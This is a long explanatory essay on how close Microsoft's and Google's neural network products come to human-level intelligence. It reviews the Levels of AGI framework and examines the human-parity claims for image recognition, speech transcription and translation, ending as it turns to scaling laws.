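# How far the neural networks sold by Microsoft and Google are from human-level intelligence

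## What Microsoft and Google sell, and what human-level intelligence means

Microsoft and Google sell access over the internet to large neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which engineers tune on examples instead of writing rules. Microsoft offers these networks through Azure, its cloud computing business, which includes a service called Foundry where companies can pick a model, test it and build software on it. Many of the models in Foundry come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Google offers networks through Google Cloud, the Gemini API (an interface for programmers) and the Gemini app. Its best-known models are its own Gemini family.

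Some people think these systems break sharply with earlier computing methods and are close to the general intelligence of a person, or already there. Others see older techniques on a larger scale, with big gaps left. Both groups rely on comparisons between machines and people, so their conclusions depend heavily on how they make those comparisons.

### From a neural network to an agent

The basic unit of a neural network takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one turns negative sums into zero). Engineers arrange these units in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The network receives a picture as the brightness values of its pixels, and text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each turned into a list of numbers.

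Training sets the weights. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, w = 2, and multiplies its input by w. For the input 3 it outputs 6, but the right answer in the training example is 9. If the error is measured as the square of the gap, it is (6 − 9)² = 9. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. Because the slope is negative, a slightly larger w would lower the error, so the training program increases w by a small step. With a step size of 0.01, w increases by 0.01 × 18 to 2.18, the output rises to 6.54 and the error falls to about 6.05. Real training repeats this for billions of weights at once, over enormous numbers of examples. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the slope for every weight by starting from the error at the output and applying the chain rule of calculus, layer by layer, back towards the input.

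Nobody writes a rule for what a cat looks like, and there is no simple way to read one off the finished weights. People have to test a network to find out what it can do.

A language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict text. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69. A network with only this training is awkward to use because it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant, or chatbot, by training it further on example answers that people wrote, and then on people's choices between pairs of answers, which makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. For recent models, they add mathematics or programming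 problems with checkable solutions, and make the sequences of tokens that led to correct results more likely. A model trained this way tends to write long intermediate working, which the industry calls reasoning or thinking, before its final answer.

An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a browser, a code editor or a file system. The model outputs a command in an agreed format, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads. This cycle repeats until the task ends. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) contrasts a chatbot, which can explain how to book a flight, with an agent, which can search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger's details and complete the booking once the customer approves. The model's weights usually stay fixed throughout. An agent's apparent memory from one day to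 the next is mostly text that the harness stores and feeds back in.

Earlier methods required people to build far more of the program by hand. In rule-based systems, experts wrote the rules, such as a list of grammar rules for translating French, and the system failed on cases the rules didn't cover. Statistical systems learned partly from data. Engineers chose which features to measure, such as the direction of edges in each patch of an image, the energy in different frequency bands of a sound, or how often one phrase translates another. A fairly simple statistical model then learned how much each feature should count. Good features took years of specialist work, and those for speech were of little use for photographs. A neural network learns both the features and how to use them from data.

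### The product lines in 2015 and in December 2026

In 2015 the two companies sold separate services for separate jobs. Microsoft launched Project Oxford that year, a set of web services for recognising faces, describing images, transcribing speech and sorting short commands by intent. Microsoft also had a translation service and Azure Machine Learning, which made predictions from tables of data, such as which customers would cancel. Google sold translation and prediction services, and at the end of the year it previewed an image-recognition service; one for speech followed in 2016. A customer who wanted to ask a spoken question about a photograph and hear the answer in Spanish had to connect several of these services, and no combination of them would have answered an open-ended question well. Some of the services already ran on neural networks.

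Eleven years later the main product is a general language model that customers pay for by the token. Microsoft opened two new OpenAI models to Foundry customers on 17 November 2026, at its Ignite conference. GPT-6.2 Astra is for the most demanding work, and GPT-6.2 Sol is for agents that run all day. Both take in text and images and produce text, according to Microsoft (2026), and Astra can also carry out a plan by operating other software. On the basic plan, Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Sol costs a quarter of that. On 20 November Microsoft began to roll out both models in Copilot, its assistant for office work (Microsoft, *Available today*, 2026).

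Access does not always come so quickly. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, entered Foundry on 3 September through a limited-access programme (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). Results for a model can circulate while most customers cannot yet use it.

Microsoft also builds its own models under the name MAI. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) introduced a batch on the opening day of Ignite, including two for programming, one for finding security flaws and one for making images. Older MAI models transcribe speech, generate voices and reason through problems. Microsoft promotes the models on price, saying that MAI Code 2 offers 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the cost. This is Microsoft's own figure, and it compares the model with another model, not with a person.

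*What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) also lists Microsoft-Decision-1.1 as generally available. Video models from the company fal, Microsoft's image models and an automatic "model router", which sends each request to one of several models, were still in preview at the time. Preview means that customers can try a feature before the company fully supports it.

Google's line changed even faster. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 for selected security specialists and early testers, and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Gulf News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon AI model for developers, businesses* (2026) reports that Argon can write up to a million tokens in one go, compared with 64,000 for earlier versions, and that Google aimed it at long tasks in programming, law and finance. Google then released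 Carbon for the hardest projects, Hydrogen for quick everyday requests and, on 18 November, Neon for work between the two. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* notes that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app's model menu. Argon had been on general sale for five weeks. A careful study with human participants takes longer than that to run, so much of the published evidence concerns models that customers have already replaced.

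According to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026), Neon handles spreadsheets, charts, images, audio and video, and has a context window of a million tokens, which is how much material it can take into account at one time. Customers choose among four thinking levels, and the higher ones use more tokens. At the highest level, Neon scored 61 points and came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models. The index ranks models against each other, so third place doesn't show how close Neon is to human-level intelligence.

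Separate services also remain. In December 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Live for spoken conversation and Gemini 4 Live Translate for interpreting in more than 70 languages. InfoCity's *Google выпустила сверхбыстрые ИИ-модели Gemini 4 Live и Live Translate* (2026) reports that Live starts to answer after 0.39 seconds and that Live Translate's lag is under two seconds, down from more than three. Buyers still choose from a catalogue, as they did in 2015, but a few of the products in it can now do a very wide range of work.

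### The Levels of AGI grid

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks, but definitions differ, and the choice of definition affects whether a system qualifies. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) includes two other definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues measure a system against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, while François Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill that a developer can produce with enough training data.

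The most useful general scheme comes from Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds Gemini, though it did not rate Google's own products highly at the time. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. It is either narrow, for a clearly bounded task or set of tasks, or general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills.

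| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
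| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the game programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

A later version of the paper, with the title *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, renames level 4 "Exceptional".

A Competent system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult, which for writing in English means the median among adults who are literate and fluent in English. To earn an overall rating, a system must reach at least that level at most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them Emerging AGI overall. In their view, Competent AGI best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. *From AGI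 to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

Morris and colleagues built no test for their scheme, and they declined to specify what share of tasks a system must pass, saying only that it would be very high. They did not require physical work, so a system could reach the top level without being able to make a bed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five degrees of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their complaint that the original has only two. The complaint is fair, because the grid may class as "narrow" both a program that can do forty kinds of office task and one that can only play chess.

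A critic needs only several tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot to show that the system falls short of a level, but its developer must show success across a broad set of tasks, including new ones, to prove that it has reached that level.

### Four questions for any claim of human level

Most headlines about human-level machines leave out at least one of four things: which people the machine is compared with, on which task, under what conditions, and whether one system does all the tasks.

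"People" can mean very different groups. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The Levels of AGI grid uses people who have the skill in question. For example, most American adults cannot translate Chinese into English, so almost any working translation program beats the median of a representative American sample. A professional translator is much harder to beat. Both baselines are valid, but a claim that mixes them up is worthless.

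A test often measures less than its name suggests. A program that picks the right label for a photograph from a fixed list has not shown that it understands photographs. When test questions are public, they or close copies of them may also be in the training data, a problem called contamination, and the score then partly measures recall. Burnell and colleagues want private questions, an outside auditor and tasks of varied difficulty. Some of these tasks should be easy for people but hard for machines, since a test made up only of exam questions would miss them.

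Test conditions include the instructions, time, tools and number of attempts. Burnell and colleagues argue that people and systems should get the same instructions, answer format and tools. In their example, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures what the system has stored, and people answering from memory are not a fair comparison. The harness also complicates comparisons, because the same model may score much higher in a better one. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. It is still the right choice for judging a product, since customers buy the whole system. Repeated runs also matter, because an agent can finish a long task once and fail it on the next attempt.

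A product can also perform better in the laboratory than in ordinary use. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best images.

A company with one program that plays Go, another that predicts protein shapes and a third that translates has three narrow systems rather than one that does all three tasks. The model router in Foundry may send different requests to different models within a single product, which makes it harder to tell from outside whether one system is doing all the work. An average score can also hide a weakness. Suppose a system has what is usually called a jagged profile, at the 99th percentile of people on nine mental abilities and at the 5th on a tenth. Its average is 89.6, which looks close to expert level. Burnell and colleagues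 look for a score above the human median on all ten abilities in their list, so the system fails their standard, and they expect such a system to struggle with some real work that most people can do.

### Three signs of a sharp break

A technology can be a sharp break from earlier ones and still be far from human-level intelligence, as the pocket calculator was. Whether neural networks are such a break is therefore a separate question from how close they are to human intelligence, and three kinds of evidence are worth looking for to answer it.

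One is a jump off the previous trend. If the error rate on a fixed test had fallen by one percentage point a year for a decade and then fell by ten points in a single year, the new method did something the old ones were not close to doing. This check requires the same test throughout and enough earlier results to establish the trend. All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look like a jump. If a system must get all ten steps of a task right, it finishes the task 11% of the time at 80% reliability per step, 35% of the time at 90%, and 60% of the time at 95%.

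Another sign is one method replacing many. When specialists in speech, vision and translation all give up their own hand-made features for the same kind of network, the way people build software has changed, regardless of the scores. The evidence for this is inside working products. The number of products on sale is a poor guide, because Google's interpreter and its programming model can be listed separately and still use the same method.

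The last sign is that tasks become possible that were not possible before at any price. One candidate is the agent that Shivam describes, which examines a codebase, finds an error, writes a fix and runs the tests. Neither company sold anything in 2015 that could do this from an ordinary written request. Faster or cheaper translation would not qualify. Any claim that a task is now possible should include a success rate, because a developer can film the one run in fifty that works, while a customer also pays for the runs that fail.

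## Images, speech and translation: the first claims of human parity

The best-known sudden improvement over an earlier trend came in 2012, in a yearly contest to name the object in a photograph. Within six years, Microsoft and Google had both reported networks that beat the human error rate on that contest, and Microsoft had also claimed parity with people at transcribing telephone calls and translating Chinese news. All of these systems are now obsolete, but the claims are still useful because other researchers examined them in detail and found how much the results depended on the choice of people and test material.

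### The ImageNet contest and the break of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that online workers labelled by hand. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest that academics ran on part of it from 2010. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, including acorns, ambulances and about 120 breeds of dog. The programs then labelled new pictures whose correct labels the organisers withheld.

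The contest ranked programs by their top-5 error, the share of pictures for which none of a program's five labels matches the official one. The contest allowed five labels because each picture has only one official label, even if it shows several things. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a program can name both without penalty. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

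| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | neural networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | neural networks | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | neural networks | 3.6% |

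The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 9.4 in 2012. Two earlier results are weak evidence of a trend, and the organisers had replaced some of the categories in both years. The other 2012 entries offer a better comparison, because every team labelled the same pictures. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team with hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Four more teams using older methods had errors between 27% and 35%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) also reports results for the network when trained on the 2010 data. Its error was 18.9%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner. The sharp improvement in 2012 was therefore real and not the result of changes to the test.

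### What the network learned

The 2010 winner first described small patches of each picture using two hand-built methods, SIFT and LBP. SIFT records the directions of the edges in a patch, and LBP records which pixels are brighter than their neighbours. Further hand-built steps combined these descriptions into the features that the statistical model used.

AlexNet is a convolutional network. It takes the red, green and blue values of a picture's pixels and slides small sets of weights, called filters, across the whole picture. For example, a filter with the weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of the pixel to its right. On a row of pixels with the brightness values 10, 10, 10, 80 and 80, it outputs 0, 0, 70 and 0, and the 70 marks an edge. A programmer could easily write this filter, but a convolutional network learns its filters in training, and those in later layers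 can respond to combinations of edges, such as a texture or the rim of a wheel.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that the first layer of a similar network at Microsoft learned mostly edge and texture detectors, which measure roughly what engineers had been measuring by hand. The gain came from the later layers, which nobody knew how to design well by hand.

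The results broke sharply with the past, but they used mathematics that was more than twenty years old. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. By 2012, researchers also had over a million labelled photographs, graphics processors fast enough to train on them, and new techniques such as dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any of them.

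Other teams switched to convolutional networks almost immediately. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used them in 2013, and that almost all did in 2014.

### The human error rate of 5.1%

In February 2015 Microsoft and Google both reported error rates below 5.1%, the human error rate given by Russakovsky and colleagues. Microsoft's network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reached 4.94%, and Google's *Batch Normalization* reported 4.82%. Both networks were research systems that customers could not buy.

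The 5.1% error rate came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had built a web page that showed a test picture beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each. The annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 pictures and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%, and nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list. Human level on this test therefore depended on how much the annotator had practised.

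The human error rate of 5.1% comes from a sample of 1,500 pictures, so it has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. Microsoft's 4.94% is lower by only two or three pictures in 1,500. Microsoft also combined six networks to reach that figure, and its best single network had an error of 5.71%, so the single annotator still did better than that network. Combining people reduces error too. On 204 pictures that both annotators labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. Counting a picture as correct when either person gets it right is more generous than averaging networks, but the result shows how far a single annotator is from the best that people can do.

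People and machines also made different mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the errors of the better human annotator and of GoogLeNet, Google's 2014 winner. They attributed 37% of the annotator's errors to fine distinctions, such as the exact breed of a dog, and another 24% to not knowing that a category existed. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused the annotator no errors. The network also had far more trouble than the annotator with drawings, plush toys and colour-filtered photographs. A test with fewer dog breeds and more toys would have given people a bigger lead.

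He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Their network was wrong on 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced Microsoft's next network, ResNet, which won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%, beating the annotator by a clear margin. Its main idea is a shortcut that adds the input of a block of layers, x, to what the layers compute, F(x), so that the block outputs x + F(x). The layers only have to learn a correction to x, and if no correction is useful, they can learn an F(x) close to zero and do little harm. This made it practical to train a network with 152 layers.

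The classification contest ended in 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25%. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives the error rate of "a trained human" as about 5%, and credits ResNet as the first system to beat it. Two other systems had beaten it months before ResNet, and the 5% figure matches the error rate of a single annotator in 2014.

### The same kind of network on new photographs

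In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked whether years of work on one test had produced networks that suited only that test. They collected new ImageNet test pictures by the original procedure, and accuracy on them was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. However, the models' ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test went with more than a point on the new one, which argues against the idea that researchers had simply tuned their networks to the old pictures. Recht's team attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures, and concluded that the networks handled even this small change badly.

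In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, including Recht, had five trained people label pictures from both test sets. Unlike the models, the people were equally accurate on each. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people. By this stricter human baseline, the 2015 reports of parity were about five years early.

For ObjectNet, a harder test than ImageNet, Andrei Barbu and colleagues paid online workers to photograph household objects at odd angles and in unusual places. Networks that did well on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these pictures. The comparison covers the 113 categories that the two collections share, with 18,574 ObjectNet pictures, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Ali Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that many of the pictures show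 cluttered scenes, while the networks were built to name one object. Accuracy recovered substantially when he cropped the pictures to the object, and *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) takes this as evidence that backgrounds caused much of the drop. The networks may therefore understand shape better than their ObjectNet scores suggest, but a customer whose photographs have backgrounds would still get the lower accuracy.

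Today's customers mostly get image recognition as part of a general language model, which can describe a photograph in sentences and answer questions about it. This goes far beyond choosing from a list of 1,000 labels, but basic perception was still weak at the start of 2026. *BabyVision*, a benchmark published that January, has 388 questions that need very little language, such as following one line through a tangle or spotting the odd shape in a group. Adults averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro, which Google sold at the time, scored 49.7%. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, so the score is dated, but it came more than ten years after the first reports of better-than-human results on ImageNet.

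### Two human error rates for the same telephone calls

Speech recognition also improved sharply, a year before AlexNet. Older systems used a statistical model, the Gaussian mixture, to match short slices of sound to speech sounds. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used a deep neural network instead, and the word error rate on a set of recorded telephone calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%.

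The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "we moved to the coast in May" and the system writes "we move to coast in May", one word is wrong and one is missing, out of seven, so the error rate is 2/7, or 28.6%. Every word counts the same, whether or not it matters to the meaning.

In October 2016 Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. They used a standard test from 2000 with two kinds of telephone call: Switchboard calls, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome calls, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. To get a human baseline, Microsoft had a commercial transcription company transcribe the recordings as part of its regular work, without telling the transcribers about the comparison.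 One person wrote each transcript and another corrected it.

George Saon and colleagues at IBM measured human transcription again in 2017 and got a very different result. They chose three transcribers with good records, had a senior colleague check their work, and used the best of the three results.

| | Switchboard error | CallHome error |
|---|---|---|
| People, as Microsoft measured them | 5.9% | 11.3% |
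| People, as IBM measured them | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Both systems had reached human level by Microsoft's baseline, the accuracy a business gets when it orders a transcript, but not by IBM's, the accuracy good transcribers can reach when they take care. On the family calls, both were far from IBM's baseline. Readers can't tell from the word "parity" in a title which baseline was used.

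Later in 2017 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the easier half of the test, equalling IBM's figure for humans. In the 2016 comparison, Microsoft's system had beaten humans by 0.1 percentage points, or about twenty of the roughly 21,000 words in the Switchboard half. Many speakers in that half also appear in the recordings researchers use for training. The system tended to confuse "uh-huh", which encourages the other person to go on, with "uh", which usually means the speaker has more to say. This counts as one wrong word in the error rate, though the two mean almost opposite things in conversation.

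Clear telephone speech in American English was a narrow test. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) lists error rates for machines and people on other recordings. In 2015 the best system listed made fewer errors than people on sentences read from a newspaper (4.98% against 8.08%). It made almost twice as many as people in noise (21.79% against 11.84%), and it also did worse than people with European accents (17.55% against 12.76%). Progress was still very quick, since the machine error rate in noise had been 67.94% a year earlier.

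The products still had trouble with some speakers years after the parity claims. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews with Black and white Americans through the commercial services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Microsoft's service had the lowest error rates, 15% and 27%, but both were well above the 5.1% the company had reported in the laboratory.

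In late 2024 Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff's *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* compared native British English listeners with several speech recognition systems. The largest version of Whisper, an OpenAI model that Microsoft has offered through Azure, did better than the listeners on speech through face masks and in artificial noise, but not in recorded pub noise, where other people are talking in the background. The smaller systems did worse than the listeners in every condition. For native speakers and single sentences, the best machines have matched or passed people in most conditions, even when the recording is poor. Overlapping voices are harder, and they are common in the meetings that businesses want to transcribe.

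Microsoft AI now lists MAI Realtime 1 alongside its transcription model, MAI Transcribe 2. Like Google's Gemini 4 Live, MAI Realtime 1 takes in speech and replies in speech. The short response time reported for Live is not evidence of accuracy, since a fast reply can still answer the wrong question.

### Google replaces its phrase-based translator

For about ten years Google Translate relied on phrase-based statistics. The system stored a large table of phrases and their likely translations, based on counts from texts available in both languages. It cut a sentence into phrases, looked them up, tried different orders and kept the version that scored best. Because it translated each phrase largely in isolation, its output often read as disjointed fragments.

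Yonghui Wu and colleagues presented the replacement, a neural network with no phrase table, in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* in September 2016. The network's encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a list of numbers that also depends on the words around it. Its decoder then writes the translation one piece at a time. Before each piece, a step called attention gives every source word a weight, so that the decoder can draw mainly on the relevant ones.

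Bilingual raters scored translations of single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, Google's old system averaged 4.885, the new one 5.428 and human translators 5.504, so the new system closed about 88% of the gap between the old system and human translators. From Chinese to English, the scores were 3.694, 4.263 and 4.636, and the new system closed about 60% of the gap. Google summarized the results as an average error reduction of 60%, where "error" means the distance from the human score rather than the number of mistakes.

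Google's translation system was a product, unlike the laboratory systems for images and speech. When Google announced the results, it was already using the system for all Chinese-to-English requests in its apps and on its website, about 18 million translations a day. The public could check this advance more easily than any other in the period.

### The dispute over Chinese news

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between bilingual raters' scores for machine and human translations of the same test set. The raters were crowd workers who saw one sentence at a time. A combination of several research systems met this standard on about 2,000 news sentences from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT).

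Using human raters was the right decision. The usual automatic score, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with one or more reference translations, so good translators can score poorly because they often choose different words. Shakirov quotes a Chinese test on which a neural network scored 40.06 and human translators scored 35.76. That was before Google launched its neural system, and Google's own raters still judged human translations from Chinese to be well ahead of that system's.

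Within months, two groups had overturned the parity claim without changing the system. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between the machine's version and a human one. When the translators saw single sentences and judged whether the meaning was right, they preferred the machine in about 50% of cases and the human in 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they saw whole documents, they preferred the machine in 37% of cases and the human in 52%.

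Raters who see only one sentence at a time cannot notice inconsistencies between sentences. A system that translates each sentence separately may call a company by one name in the first paragraph and another in the third, or turn "she" into "he" halfway through, even though each sentence is fine on its own. Since people read news as whole articles, the document result is the one that matters in practice. In the same experiment, the professionals preferred the human version for fluency even when rating single sentences, which suggests that using crowd workers as raters had also favored the machine.

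Antonio Toral and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also found that about half of the "Chinese" source sentences had been translated from English news. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep some of the original language's structure, so it is easier to translate back into English than text first written in Chinese. When the team counted only sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations scored higher than the machine translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than raters with no translation training did.

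Hassan and colleagues had followed the normal practice of their field, and they published their data, so others could check it quickly. The test was good enough while machines were clearly worse than people, but it missed smaller differences once the two were close.

### Translation against human references since 2022

WMT has since adopted most of what the critics asked for. In its most careful evaluations, trained raters mark every error in a translation and classify each one by type and severity. They mark the human reference translation the same way, so it is ranked with the machine translations.

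Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed these rankings and found that the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024.

| Language pair, 2024 | Place of the human translation | Share of its segments with an error |
|---|---|---|
| English to German (two human versions) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
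| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

This is much stronger evidence than Microsoft had in 2018, because the raters are trained and the result holds in three language pairs. But as in the Switchboard dispute, the human benchmark is a weak point. The systems are compared with whatever human translation the organisers obtained, and its quality varies a lot. In the Chinese-to-English round of 2023, the human version came 12th of 16 and had errors in 86.7% of its segments. Beating a translation like that shows only that a machine is better than careless work. The 2024 results suggest that the best systems now translate ordinary text at least as well as a typical paid translator, but they don't settle whether the systems can match an expert who has enough time.

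Automatic scores cannot settle the question either. Kim and colleagues replaced names in correct reference translations with other names, such as one painter's with another's. A good measure should then give the translation being tested a lower score against the altered reference. chrF, which counts shared sequences of letters, raised the score in 98% of cases, and even the best of the newer measures raised it in 23%.

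WMT responded by making its task harder. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) chose texts for their difficulty and gave the systems whole documents of several paragraphs. They evaluated 60 systems, including 24 language models and popular online translation services whose output they collected themselves, so the comparison includes products that customers can use. Professional annotators judged the results in half of the 30 language pairs.

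Unaided human translations are disappearing as a standard for judging machine translation. For its 2026 test data, WMT (2026) planned to supply references for only some language pairs, and to make them from machine translations that people correct or software selects. This is a sensible way to get good references cheaply, but beating one is weak evidence that a machine is better than a translator who works alone.

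### One design in three fields

The strongest evidence for a break in method is how quickly ideas moved between the fields. Hand-designed features could not have moved this way. Microsoft published the ResNet shortcut in December 2015 for labelling photographs. In September 2016 Google added the same kind of shortcut between the layers of its translation product, and in October Microsoft's speech system included a version of ResNet that worked on sound.

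This and the jumps on fixed tests are two of the three signs of a sharp break. The third sign, tasks that no earlier system could do, is missing, because dictation, image search and machine translation were all on sale before 2011. Neural networks made them much better, and in some cases good enough for people to rely on.

The parity claims are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, though some people used them that way. In 2016 Shakirov divided the human cortex into regions by function and argued that neural networks already worked at about human level for 70% of it, based partly on ImageNet scores. Networks had gone from AlexNet to human level on that test in less than three years, so he thought it reasonable to expect a similar wait for human-level reasoning and considered human-level AI quite possible within five to ten years. But his own table showed people ahead on three of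 four speech tests. More importantly, he treated a score for choosing among 1,000 labels as a measure of everything a brain region does with images, then assumed that other abilities would follow at the same speed.

The systems behind these claims were also separate programs. The 2015 image network could only output scores for 1,000 labels, so Microsoft had to train other networks, on other data, to transcribe speech and translate text.

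## Larger language models: a leap or a steady climb

In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many language tasks without retraining. Until then, a customer with a new task usually needed a new network, or at least more training on thousands of labelled examples.

### One network for many jobs

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, also called parameters. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), that was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. GPT-3 is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer uses the attention step from Google's translator throughout, so each token can draw on all the tokens before it.

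Predicting text draws on many skills, because people write down almost every kind of mental work. Predicting the next token after "The Spanish for window is" requires vocabulary, and predicting the one after "17 + 25 =" requires arithmetic. A network that keeps lowering its error across a large part of the web has to learn some of both.

The user sets the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues. A shop that wants to sort customer messages could list "my parcel hasn't come" with the label "delivery", "the shirt is too small" with "returns" and "you charged me twice" with "payment", and then add "where is my order?" with no label. The most likely continuation is "delivery". The network's weights stay the same, and the next user can give it a translation task. Microsoft's 2015 service for sorting short commands worked only after developers had labelled examples and trained it.

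Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-3 did better than specially trained systems on two question-answering tests. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than guessing. OpenAI also warned that training on so much web text had caused contamination problems with some of the tests. Still, it sold access to GPT-3 from 2020, so customers could try the model on their own tasks.

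This is stronger evidence of a sharp break than the parity claims, because one set of weights did many jobs. GPT-3 could also write a passable page on almost any subject on request, which no earlier product could do, and people had trouble telling some of its news articles from human ones. Yet GPT-3 was largely a bigger version of a model OpenAI had released a year earlier, so researchers wanted to know how regular the effect of size was.

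### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They summarised the results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

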